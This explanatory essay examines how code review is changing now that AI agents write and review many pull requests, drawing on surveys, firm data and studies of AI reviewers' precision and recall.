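# Code review when people and AI both write the code

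## What is code review for, and who now writes and reviews the code?

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it is added. For most of the practice's history, both author and reviewer were people. Now AI agents, which are language models equipped to edit files, run commands and carry out tasks with many steps, write a large share of the changes, and AI tools also read and comment on them. EconoTimes reports in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the changes developers proposed in September 2026 on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, up from 17% in March.

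### The path of a pull request

Suppose a programmer wants to fix the way an online shop rounds sales tax. The shop's code sits in a repository, a shared store that holds the program's files and the history of their changes. The programmer opens a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main program alone, and saves the edits there as commits, small recorded steps with a note on each. Then comes the pull request: a proposal to merge the branch, which means accepting its changes into the shared program. (Meta calls a pull request a diff. Elsewhere a diff is the display of the lines that a change adds and removes.)

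A pull request puts the description, commits, diff and discussion in one place, as GitHub's *About pull requests* explains. Automated checks usually run first. They build the program and run its tests. One test might compute the tax on a known basket and compare the result with the right answer. If a check fails, the programmer can fix the code before anyone else spends time on it.

A reviewer then reads the diff. The author may pick the reviewer, or the platform may send a review request to the "code owners", the people responsible for the changed files. GitHub's *Pull requests* notes that if the pull request is a draft, this request goes out once the author marks it as ready. The reviewer comments on particular lines, perhaps asking why the code rounds each item and not the total. The author answers or pushes another commit, which makes the checks run again.

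At the end of a review, the reviewer approves the change, asks for further changes, or only comments. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and a repository can automatically cancel an approval when new code arrives after it, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. Owners and administrators can still merge without any approval. If the team merges the new rounding and it overcharges customers, they can revert (undo) the merge.

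### From inspection meetings to comments on a screen

Programmers of the 1940s to 1960s had no routine for code review. They worked mostly alone and asked a colleague when they got stuck, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). Formal code review dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM described the code inspection. A small team made up of a designer, a coder, a tester and a moderator prepared individually, then met to go through the code and record the faults. The coder fixed the faults and the moderator checked the fixes. Fagan reported that inspections could catch up to 80% of errors before testing began.

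They also took a lot of people's time. In the 1990s Lawrence Votta questioned whether the meetings were necessary, and found that inspectors spotted most faults while preparing alone. Johnson and Tjahjono compared inspections with and without meetings and found no significant difference in the faults detected. Contributors to open-source projects such as Linux and Apache lived too far apart to meet, so they posted changes to mailing lists, and whoever had the knowledge or the time replied.

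Web tools made this orderly. Google introduced an internal one, Mondrian, in 2006, and GitHub, which launched in 2008, popularized the pull request. Teams then automated the more mechanical checks, so builds and tests ran before a person looked at the code. This led to today's lightweight review, in which one or two people usually read the change without meeting and respond within hours or a day. Votta's finding was a good reason to drop the meeting but not the preparation, which pull requests don't require reviewers to do.

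### What reviewers expected, and what they wrote

Finding faults is the obvious purpose of all this, but it has never been the only one. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), studied review at Microsoft. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments from real reviews by subject. They asked the programmers to rank their reasons for reviewing:

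| Purpose | What it covers | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | Faults in logic or design | 44% |
| Code improvement | Readability, consistency, unused code | 39% |
| Alternative solutions | A better way to do the same job | 17% |
| Team awareness | Colleagues know what is about to change | 9% |
| Knowledge transfer | Author and reviewer learn from each other | 8% |
| Shared ownership | More than one person knows each part | 6% |

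The shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have ranked more than one answer first. Managers often added that nobody should be able to change the program "secretly". This is a different kind of purpose, because a required approval serves it even when the reviewer finds nothing. The requirement stops one person, whether careless or malicious, from changing the program alone.

The comments did not match the ranking. Code improvements made up 29% of the comments and defects 14%, making defects the fourth most common of nine categories. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 were about logic, typically small slips such as a wrong condition, and only 5 were about security. Several interviewees complained that reviewers focused on formatting because it was easy.

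This evidence comes from one company and one review tool, and counting comments doesn't measure how many defects reviewers missed or what colleagues learned by reading without commenting. But the interviews support the same conclusion and suggest that the cause was reviewers' trouble understanding the change. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding. About 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. When the description didn't explain enough, reviewers ran the code or wrote to the author. They also often asked in person, between 20% and 40% of the time.

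### Four ways to write a change

In 2013 the author whom the reviewer went to see had written the code. Today the work divides between person and machine in at least four ways:

- A person writes the code alone.
- A person writes with autocomplete. A model proposes the next few words or lines, and the person accepts, edits or ignores each proposal.
- A person directs an agent, describing the task, looking at the result and asking for corrections, while the agent edits the files and runs the tests.
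- An agent works from a ticket, a written description of a bug or a wanted feature. On GitHub a user can assign such a ticket to the Copilot agent, which does the work, opens a pull request and then asks that user for a review.

These ways of writing code differ in how much of the change a person thinks through before it enters the codebase. With autocomplete, the computer suggests and the human chooses, a description that *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) borrows from an older scale of automation. When a person gives the AI a ticket, they may contribute one paragraph of instructions.

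A single pull request can go through several of these stages. For example, an agent drafts the tax fix from a ticket, a programmer corrects the rounding by hand with autocomplete switched on, and the agent then adds tests. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, people can ask the agent for changes in a comment or push their own commits to its branch. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied only pull requests that agents opened to repair earlier merged changes by agents. Agents wrote every commit in 76.4% of them, and the rest had at least one commit from someone else.

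"AI-written" is therefore a loose label even when everyone is candid. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format from the maker of a coding tool, is meant to be more precise. It records provenance, or how a change was made, down to ranges of lines. The possible values are human, AI, mixed and unknown. But "mixed" covers both a person's edits to AI output and an AI's edits to a person's code, which a reviewer might well want to treat differently.

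Most code carries no such record, so researchers look for traces, which are often incomplete. Some agents commit under their own account, others add a line to the commit message, and many work under the developer's name and leave no trace. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several kinds of trace and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A search for the agent's own account alone would have found 3.3% of them. Even the combined count is a minimum. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that inline suggestions and generated code that a developer commits by hand leave no marker.

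These gaps can distort a study's results. Chung and Hassan examined 29,585 pull requests from AI coding tools, mostly from mid-2025, and assumed that whichever account made the first commit had started the pull request. By this measure, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests from Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people started more than 95% of those from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. But Khosravani and Mockus found that Codex, OpenAI's agent, has more pull requests than any other agent and is hardly ever listed as the author of a commit. Many of the pull requests counted as started by people are therefore probably Codex's work under a user's name. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) has a similar bias because it counts a change as purely human when it shows no sign of AI. It therefore describes its AI share as a lower bound.

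Reviewers face the same uncertainty with less time to resolve it. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), they rarely know who or what produced a given line, so they guess from the description, tests, commit history and how the contributor answers questions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore studies perceived authorship, meaning the reviewer's belief at the time about who or what wrote the code.

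Roles are easier to define than the authorship of individual lines. An AI author is a model or agent that wrote all or most of a change, with or without a person directing it. The human author of record is the person who submits the change and is responsible for it, whoever wrote the code.

### AI reviewers, fixed-rule tools and how to score them

Static analysers were checking code long before language models could. They examine a program without running it and report whatever breaks their rules, such as a value that may be empty when the program needs it. Facebook's Infer is one example, and Google built a platform called Tricorder to show such warnings during review. The rules are fixed, so the same code normally produces the same warnings. However, general rules don't cover decisions specific to one business, such as whether a shop should round tax per item.

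An AI reviewer is a model or agent that reads a change and comments on it, approves it or rejects it. It can compare the diff with the ticket and question the design, which a static analyser cannot do. It can also report a fault that does not exist, or give different comments on a second run. CodeRabbit and Sourcery are AI reviewers. Some agents that write code now review it too, so AI can both write and review a pull request, as Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) observe in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*. Since September 2026, Copilot's approval can count toward the number of approvals a GitHub repository requires, if an administrator turns the setting on (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

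Two measures of how well a reviewer, human or machine, finds faults are recall, the share of the real faults that the reviewer finds, and precision, the share of the reviewer's findings that are real faults. If a change contains ten faults and a reviewer reports eight problems, six of them real, recall is 60% and precision is 75%. Recall alone is not enough to judge a reviewer, because flagging every line gives perfect recall without helping anyone locate the faults.

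Precision is easier to measure than recall, because someone can check each finding. Measuring recall requires knowing every fault in a change, which nobody does for real code. Researchers can plant faults or track what goes wrong after the merge. Reverts are a common but rough signal, because a team may revert a sound change when plans shift, or patch a faulty one instead of reverting it. Counting later fixes can overstate faults, because a fix may touch the same files without repairing the earlier change. Of the agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed, 22.9% had a later fix touching the same files within 30 days of merging. The figure fell to 4.5% when they checked whether the fix repaired the earlier change.

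### When the author cannot explain the change

Lightweight review depends on the author understanding the change. A single reviewer reading a diff can ask the author why the code does what it does, and anyone who wrote the code themselves had to understand it at least roughly. With AI, someone can submit working code without having read it, so the reviewer can no longer assume that the author understands it.

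Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of the survey respondents, 24% said that at least half the time, they encountered an author who could not explain or justify a change. Forty-nine percent said this happened more often than before AI-assisted authoring, and 26% said it happened less often. One interviewee said the usual answer to a question about a design choice was "AI just did this and I left it like that."

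These answers are recollections from the 9% of invited developers whose responses the researchers could use, and they are mixed. Respondents were about evenly split on whether they now more often lacked the author's reasoning when they needed it. Pull request descriptions seem to have improved, since 47% said descriptions lacked needed context less often than before, while 20% said more often. That is consistent with models writing the descriptions, though the survey did not test this. If so, a clear description is no longer much evidence that the author understands the code. One interviewee has also stopped treating a colleague's record of working code as a reason to read less closely, and now reviews every pull request as carefully as if an intern had submitted it.

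GitHub treats the person who assigns a ticket to Copilot much like an author. That person's approval does not count, and another reviewer has to approve the change. This keeps a second reader involved, but neither of them wrote the code. If the reviewer asks why the code rounds tax per item, the person who assigned the ticket may have to ask the agent.

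## Can people keep up with AI-written code, and do they catch its faults?

An agent can draft a pull request in minutes, but the people who know that part of the program still have to find time to read it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Half of them said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey, so it is worth comparing the answers with records of what developers did.

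### What happens to review when a firm adopts agents

Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing, holds such records. Chen and Stratton (2026) used them in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* to study how AI coding tools change a firm's output. The August 2026 version of the paper covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data combine activity on GitHub and similar platforms with calendars, staff records, AI coding tool use, and tickets in Jira, a task-tracking program. This let the two economists follow work from the first edit to the finished ticket.

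They separated the effect of agents from general trends by comparing firms that adopted agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another in September. Between winter and summer, the first firm's output changes because of both the agents and industry trends, such as a hiring slump, while the second firm's output changes only because of the trends. Subtracting the second change from the first estimates the agents' effect.

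This is a staggered difference-in-differences design, which works only if the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because legal checks, security checks and pilots delay adoption by different amounts for reasons largely unrelated to a firm's growth. That is plausible, but a firm that hurries agents through approval may also be making other changes.

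Chen and Stratton updated the paper on November 14. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarizes the update, which covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode about the study, also reports 655 firms. The estimates differ between the versions but agree in direction. In the table, the August figures for review time and comments come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper. All the November figures come from Woodruff.

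| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November update |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

Reviewers also requested changes more often, on about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%, according to Pipeline Mag. The size of pull requests did not change significantly, so longer diffs don't explain the slowdown. According to Woodruff's summary, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself then took 58.5% longer.

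One possible reason that a diff of the same size needs more comments and revisions is that agents' drafts are worse. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes both the number of drafts and their quality, and either change can create a queue. Pipeline Mag favors the quality explanation and argues that adding reviewers would address the wrong problem.

Reviews may also have slowed because firms became stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-generated commits caused outages, new rules required a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code. Only one senior person on the project could approve changes, and that person looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week. At a firm like that, reviews would slow down even if the agents' code were as good as anyone else's. It is impossible to tell from the averages whether worse drafts, stricter rules or both slowed reviews.

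Finished work rose much less than code. Chen and Stratton counted Jira issues, which a team marks as resolved once the code is running for users. The August version ruled out an increase of more than 12%, but the November version estimates 13.7%, so it is no longer safe to say that agents produce more code but no more finished work. The newer data cover five more months, presumably with better agents, and a different set of firms. Both versions show a gap between code and finished work. Bigger issues don't seem to explain it, because when Chen and Stratton used a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, the average did not change.

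Earlier AI assistants (autocomplete and chat tools) had smaller effects. They raised commits by 9% but had no statistically significant effect on lines of code or pull requests.

Firms did not make large staff cuts in response to agents. The August version rules out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%, though its estimate for engineers alone is too imprecise to exclude a fall of up to 13.8%. Woodruff reports that work shifted from coding to review, with coding labor falling an estimated 22.7% and review labor rising 43.4%. Most reviews came from people who already knew the code, so a firm cannot quickly fix the shortage by hiring.

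The update also simulates the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but they explain why managers will want faster review. Woodruff worries that managers will speed it up by lowering the standard for approval, which a dashboard would not distinguish from using better tools and making smaller changes.

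### Why more code yields few extra releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. A same-year comparison would have been less reliable because many apparent non-users were already using AI privately.

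Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions of a program). Pipeline Mag, citing a sample of more than 500,000 developers, gives higher figures for commits and projects but the same 1.3 times for releases.

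Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak link". Each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and if the two cannot easily replace each other, the scarcer one limits the result. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two must be used in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and higher values mean that more of one can more easily make up for less of the other.

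A simplified, single-stage version shows how strong this limit is. Let A be the code that AI supplies and H the human effort, with equal weights. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling A while H stays at 1 raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises it by about 26%, and adding even more code can't raise it beyond that. The full model has several stages and estimates the weights from data, but there too, more code hardly helps once human effort is the limit.

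Review may account for only part of this limit. The biggest drop, from 17.3 times the lines to 2.5 times the pull requests, comes before a reviewer normally sees the change. Much of it may only reflect how easily an agent produces lines of code. Between a pull request and a release, people also have to decide what belongs in the product and when to ship it, and a team that releases once a month may put more into each release without releasing more often. Demirer and colleagues' data therefore support the idea of a general human bottleneck, while Chen and Stratton provide the better evidence that review is part of it.

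Faster review wouldn't guarantee that more software gets used. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. There was apparently little demand for some of the extra apps. The study doesn't cover software that firms build for internal use or sell to other businesses.

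### Do overloaded reviewers rubber-stamp?

Reviewers with too much to read might be expected to rubber-stamp changes, which means approving them without examining them. Woodruff argued that most teams end up doing this, but took a different view two days later when writing about the November update. Its estimates showed reviewers leaving more comments and sending more work back, which reviewers who rubber-stamp don't do. Reported bugs per developer also didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimate was a slight decrease.

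Reviewers themselves gave Newman and colleagues a different account. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs", and another said that authors in a rush want an approval, not a review. In the survey, 47% said they now more often review less thoroughly than they want to, while 19% said they do so less often.

For the interviews, Newman and colleagues mainly approached the developers who had commented on the most pull requests in two large repositories, so the interviews reflect heavy review loads. For the survey, they reached a broader group by emailing 28,130 randomly chosen developers who had recently posted a review comment. They collected answers from July 29 to August 21, 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews.

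Most of the 2,590 respondents were not asked about change over time. The researchers assigned 40% to the part about difficulties, asked for comparisons only from people who had worked before AI-assisted authoring, and showed each of them only some of the questions. Between 242 and 317 people answered each comparison in the table below. With that many answers, the 47% to 19% split is very unlikely to be chance, but it still comes from a few hundred people at one company.

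| What the reviewer experienced | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| A less thorough review than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Subtly incorrect code | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Code that repeated an existing function | 27% | 39% | 26% |

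Fifty-six percent of respondents also said that review drained them more than before, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee keeps hearing developers ask, "When do I do my own work?"

Reviews can take longer and go through more revisions even when reviewers feel they are skimming, partly because review time can include waiting. A pull request that waits three days for ten minutes of attention has a long review time. Woodruff's figures allow a rough estimate of the attention each change gets. If review labor rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, labor per pull request rose by only about 6%, though the two percentages may not have quite the same base. The duration of the review itself rose by far more, 58.5%, and some of that increase is probably time spent waiting for the author to reply or push a fix.

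Reviewers can also request more changes because the code has more faults, even if they catch a smaller share of them, so the number of requests alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching a larger share. Suppose 16 of every 100 pull requests used to need changes and reviewers caught 13 of those. If 40 now need changes and reviewers catch 25, requests have nearly doubled, roughly as in Chen and Stratton's data, but the share caught has fallen from 81% to 63%, and the number of faulty pull requests that get through has risen from 3 to 15. If only 27 now need changes, the same 25 requests mean the share caught has risen to 93%.

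Bug reports give some support to the more optimistic view, since users and colleagues would probably report more bugs if many more faults were getting through. But Jira tickets don't measure outages, and some faults take months to surface. Woodruff also points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most.

The survey question was about the review that people *wanted* to do, and that standard may have risen. Of the respondents, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem. Reviewers who have to decide whether a change should exist at all may do more than before and still feel they haven't done enough.

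Individual pull requests also vary widely around the averages. Even after the increase, reviewers requested no changes on about three quarters of them. Most of those may have been fine, but any rubber-stamped changes would be among them. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the size of pull requests, while 60% of survey respondents met oversized ones more often. Both can be true because more pull requests means more large ones, even if the typical size stays the same. The company in the survey may also differ from Jellyfish's customers.

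Overload shows up mainly as queues and tired reviewers, and probably as shallow reviews of some changes. The evidence doesn't support the claim that reviewers have generally given up. Neither study measured what share of the faults reviewers caught.

### How people review agents' pull requests

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by agents and people. They looked at public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, the site's version of a bookmark. Of 33,596 pull requests by agents, 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had any recorded involvement by a person.

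Much of the gap in these figures seems to come from which repositories agents work in, and not from maintainers letting agents' work through unread. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, 71% of the agents' pull requests and 65% of the people's had a recorded review. A person took part in 30% and 31% of them, respectively.

What people did in those reviews was quite different:

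- Only people reviewed 8% of the agents' reviewed pull requests, compared with 25% of those by human authors. Mixed reviews, with both people and AI tools commenting, were more common for agents' work (34% against 22%).
- People wrote 28% of the comments on agents' pull requests and 44% of the comments on those by human authors.
- Of the comments that people wrote on agents' pull requests, 26% were instructions to an AI tool, such as asking it to fix a formatting error. On human authors' pull requests the share was under 2%.

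Duma and colleagues counted about 0.6 comments by people per reviewed pull request from an agent and 1.1 per reviewed pull request from a person, excluding instructions and messages to other automated tools. The counts include remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me), "thanks" and reminders to rerun the tests, because the researchers could not reliably separate these from substantive comments.

Half as much commentary does not necessarily mean half as much scrutiny. A maintainer can read a change closely and approve it without comment, but Duma and colleagues would count that pull request as unreviewed. They also did not adjust for size or complexity, so agents may have been making easier changes. An instruction to an agent can also reflect careful reading. A reviewer who notices that the tax code rounds each item and tells the agent to round the total instead has identified the fault and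 requested the fix in one comment.

Still, the figures are a reason to be careful with the usual measures of oversight. A manager who counts comments would score two pull requests the same if each had two comments from a person, even if one person was questioning the design and the other was telling a bot to rerun a check.

### Repeated code and fewer angry comments

A more specific test is whether reviewers react to a known weakness in the code. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at redundancy, meaning new code that does what existing code already does. Redundant code often works when someone merges it but can cause trouble later. If a shop's code has two functions that calculate sales tax and the rate changes, a programmer may update one without knowing about the other.

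Software can easily detect copied text, but Huang and colleagues expected models to produce subtler copies, with the same logic but different names and wording. To find these, they used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar lists. They compared every new function in a pull request with every function already in the repository and used the highest similarity as the pull request's score. They excluded functions that the author had only moved or renamed.

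In 617 pull requests from crewAI, a busy repository, the average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Common measures of code quality would not have shown this difference. Across a larger set of 3,858 pull requests to Python projects, agents and people added nearly the same number of lines on average, and both very rarely made highly complex changes.

These scores measure resemblance, which does not prove duplication. A score near 1 would mean that a new function is almost equivalent to an old one, and both averages are far below that. The result also comes from only one repository. But it fits Newman and colleagues' survey, where more people reported an increase than a decrease in code that repeats an existing function, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

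Huang and colleagues then ran the human comments from the larger set through a program that classifies emotions. Most comments were neutral, whether an agent or a person had written the pull request. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's were more often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. They conclude that reviewers relax when agents' code looks right and passes the tests, so they don't check whether it repeats other code.

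This may be true, but Huang and colleagues didn't test it. They did not check whether reviewers noticed the redundancy in the pull requests, and a reviewer can point out a duplicate function without getting angry. The classifier was trained on general English, so it may also misread technical discussion.

Duma and colleagues' results from the same dataset suggest a simpler explanation for some of the calm in reviewers' comments. If a quarter of the human comments on agents' work are instructions to AI tools, many of them will sound neutral. "Use the existing function" may show no emotion and still be the right criticism. Reviewers also have less reason to be angry at an agent, which will not be embarrassed or learn its lesson. The redundancy result is the stronger half of the study, and friendly comments are weak evidence that reviewers missed the redundancy.

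### Why plausible code is hard to review

Even a diligent reviewer can find an agent's code harder to understand than a colleague's. In the survey that Kerner reports, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

AI-written code is hard to review partly because it looks polished. People writing in a hurry often leave careless names, leftover notes or missing tests, which a reviewer can take as a sign to slow down. An agent can produce tidy names and a full set of tests whether or not the logic is right. Suppose it writes code that rounds the tax on each item when the shop should round the tax on the total. At a rate of 8%, three items at $0.99 come to 24 cents of tax either way, so a test with that basket passes. Three items at $1.05 come to 24 cents with the wrong method and 25 cents with the right one. Nothing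 in the diff looks wrong, so to catch the fault the reviewer has to know the shop's rule and think of a basket where the two methods give different amounts of tax.

One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke the way people almost always view mail. The team realized this only after the merge. Interviewees said that changes like this often pass their tests, and that it takes someone who knows the wider product to see the damage, so adding reviewers is not enough if they don't know the code.

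AI-written code can also include parts that the person submitting it did not intend. Suppose the tax fix also contains a branch for foreign currencies. A colleague would probably have added it for a reason, perhaps a plan to sell in Canada, but an agent may have added it because similar programs have one. An interviewee who keeps finding such extras now asks authors whether they meant to include them, and "often the answer is no". The extra code may work, but somebody will have to maintain it. In the survey, 38% said they more often saw pull requests that dealt with something unimportant or unnecessary, and 25% said less often.

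Better descriptions have not solved this, as 42% of respondents spend extra time understanding poorly explained changes more often, while 25% do so less often. This is probably because a generated description can cover in detail what the code does but leave out why anyone wanted it, such as the background about Canada that a reviewer needs to judge the currency branch.

Going back to the author doesn't always help, either. One interviewee described trying to coach an author's AI through a change it never got right, and felt all the responsibility had moved to the reviewer. Another no longer felt like a mentor, just "a pass through back to these LLMs". In the survey, 62% agreed that reviews felt less like a chance to mentor. Losing that chance also affects later reviews, because a colleague who learns why the shop rounds the total can catch the same fault next time, while an agent may need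 the rule written down.

The survey shows no decline on some points. Respondents were less likely than before to see the same kinds of mistakes across pull requests, and code that broke the team's conventions was about as common as before. Agents seem to have made some faults rarer but left reviewers with more of those that take knowledge to find.

### When an AI reviewer comments first

Many reviewers now open a pull request that already has AI comments on it. Of the survey respondents Newman and colleagues asked about such comments, 89% had checked whether they were valid or relevant, and 57% had used them to understand the change or decide where to look. Checking a comment protects a reviewer from a false alarm, but it doesn't reveal a fault the AI never mentioned. If the AI flags four lines about formatting, the reviewer may spend their time on those and miss an error in the rounding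 rule. AI could also have the opposite effect, as one interviewee expected, by clearing away small problems and leaving people free to think about the design.

A controlled experiment could show which effect is stronger, which people's own accounts of how they use comments cannot do. Researchers would plant known faults in a set of changes, randomly split reviewers into two groups, and show the AI's comments to only one group. They would then compare how many faults each group found in the places where the AI had made no comment. If the group with comments found fewer there, the comments had narrowed the search, even if that group found more faults overall.

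## How does an AI reviewer work, and how many faults does it find?

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) describes an earlier trial with 29 professional developers. Those who started from an AI-generated review looked mainly at the code it flagged and overlooked problems elsewhere. How much harm this does depends on how many faults the AI reviewer misses.

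### From the diff to the comments

Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for one commercial AI reviewer, describes a review that can start when a pull request opens, after each push, or on request. Several agents then work in parallel, each reading the diff and the surrounding code for a different kind of fault.

Sashiko, an open-source reviewer for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), divides the work in a similar way. The Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5* lists seven separate readings of each change, for its purpose, whether the code does what the description claims, the order in which the code runs, memory use, locks (which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once), security and hardware.

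The agents often can't tell from a diff alone whether a change is right, so they also fetch related code, such as the functions that call the changed one, and read the project's rules. Anthropic's reviewer looks in CLAUDE.md for general project instructions and in REVIEW.md for review-only instructions, which override its defaults. The online shop could write "round sales tax on the total" in either file. Without that line, an agent would have to work out the rule from other code, if any shows it.

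The agents then propose findings. Suppose one reports that the tax on three items at $1.05 comes out a cent short, and another reports that the function crashes on an empty basket. A verification step checks each finding against how the code behaves. If the checkout page never passes an empty basket to the function, this step should discard the second finding.

Running the code is often the best check, but agents seldom do it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, recorded the steps that ten models took during reviews. Reading and searching made up 75% of the steps, and running code made up 8%. Running code helped on one task, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 installed a development kit and built a small probe, which proved that the packaged program lacked a library file.

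Finally, the reviewer merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them. Anthropic's tool attaches each comment to the relevant line and labels it as important, a nit (a minor point) or pre-existing (a fault that was there before this change). The tool does not approve or block the pull request. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

### Where faults and false alarms slip through

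Recall depends mostly on the proposing step. Yang and colleagues gave six of the strongest models pull requests that each contained a known bug. The agent opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. So only about a tenth of the misses can come from never opening the right file. In the rest, the agent opened the file but didn't recognize the bug.

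One reason is that agents assume that what they read is correct. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a comment in the code both described the intended behavior, which the code did not implement. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

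An agent can also recognize a fault and leave it out of the report. Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, tested this on 1,438 changes in the programming language Go. They counted a success when at least one of the AI's comments led to exactly the code the human author ended up with. The model succeeded on 17.15% of the changes when they asked for only the most important problem, and on 21.83% when they asked for every problem it could find.

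Adding the surrounding function and similar code from other files in the same pull request raised this to 25.59%. In one example, a new test function called an outdated version of an interface. Given only those lines, the model suggested an extra safety check. When it was also given a neighboring file that used the newer version, it suggested switching to that version, as the human reviewer had. The extra code sometimes caused the model to miss other problems, so Sun and colleagues combined the comments from runs with and without it and reached 28.00%.

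Precision depends mostly on the verification step, since a person will probably see any false candidate that passes it. But verification can also discard real faults, for example if the agent wrongly concludes that the checkout page blocks empty baskets. Anthropic's command for reviewing code before a pull request lets the user choose an effort level. At low and medium effort, it reports only its highest-confidence findings. At higher levels, it covers more but may include doubtful findings.

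A better review can improve both measures at once. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, had four models criticize and revise their own reviews. All four then found more of the known bugs, and a larger share of their comments was useful. But even after builders have made a reviewer as good as they can, they have to decide how confident it must be before it posts a comment.

### What a stricter setting costs

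Suppose a team opens 100 pull requests, 20 of which contain a serious fault. An AI reviewer flags 12 of the faulty ones and also 12 of the 80 clean ones. The team then tries a stricter setting:

| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty pull requests flagged, of 20 | 12 | 9 |
| Clean pull requests flagged, of 80 | 12 | 4 |
| Precision | 50% | 69% |
| Recall | 60% | 45% |

The stricter reviewer is much more pleasant to use because more than two thirds of the problems it flags are real. But it misses 11 of the 20 faults, compared with 8 at the original setting.

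OpenAI chose the stricter end for the reviewer in Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers bypass a noisy tool, which then protects nobody. They describe the value of a finding as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

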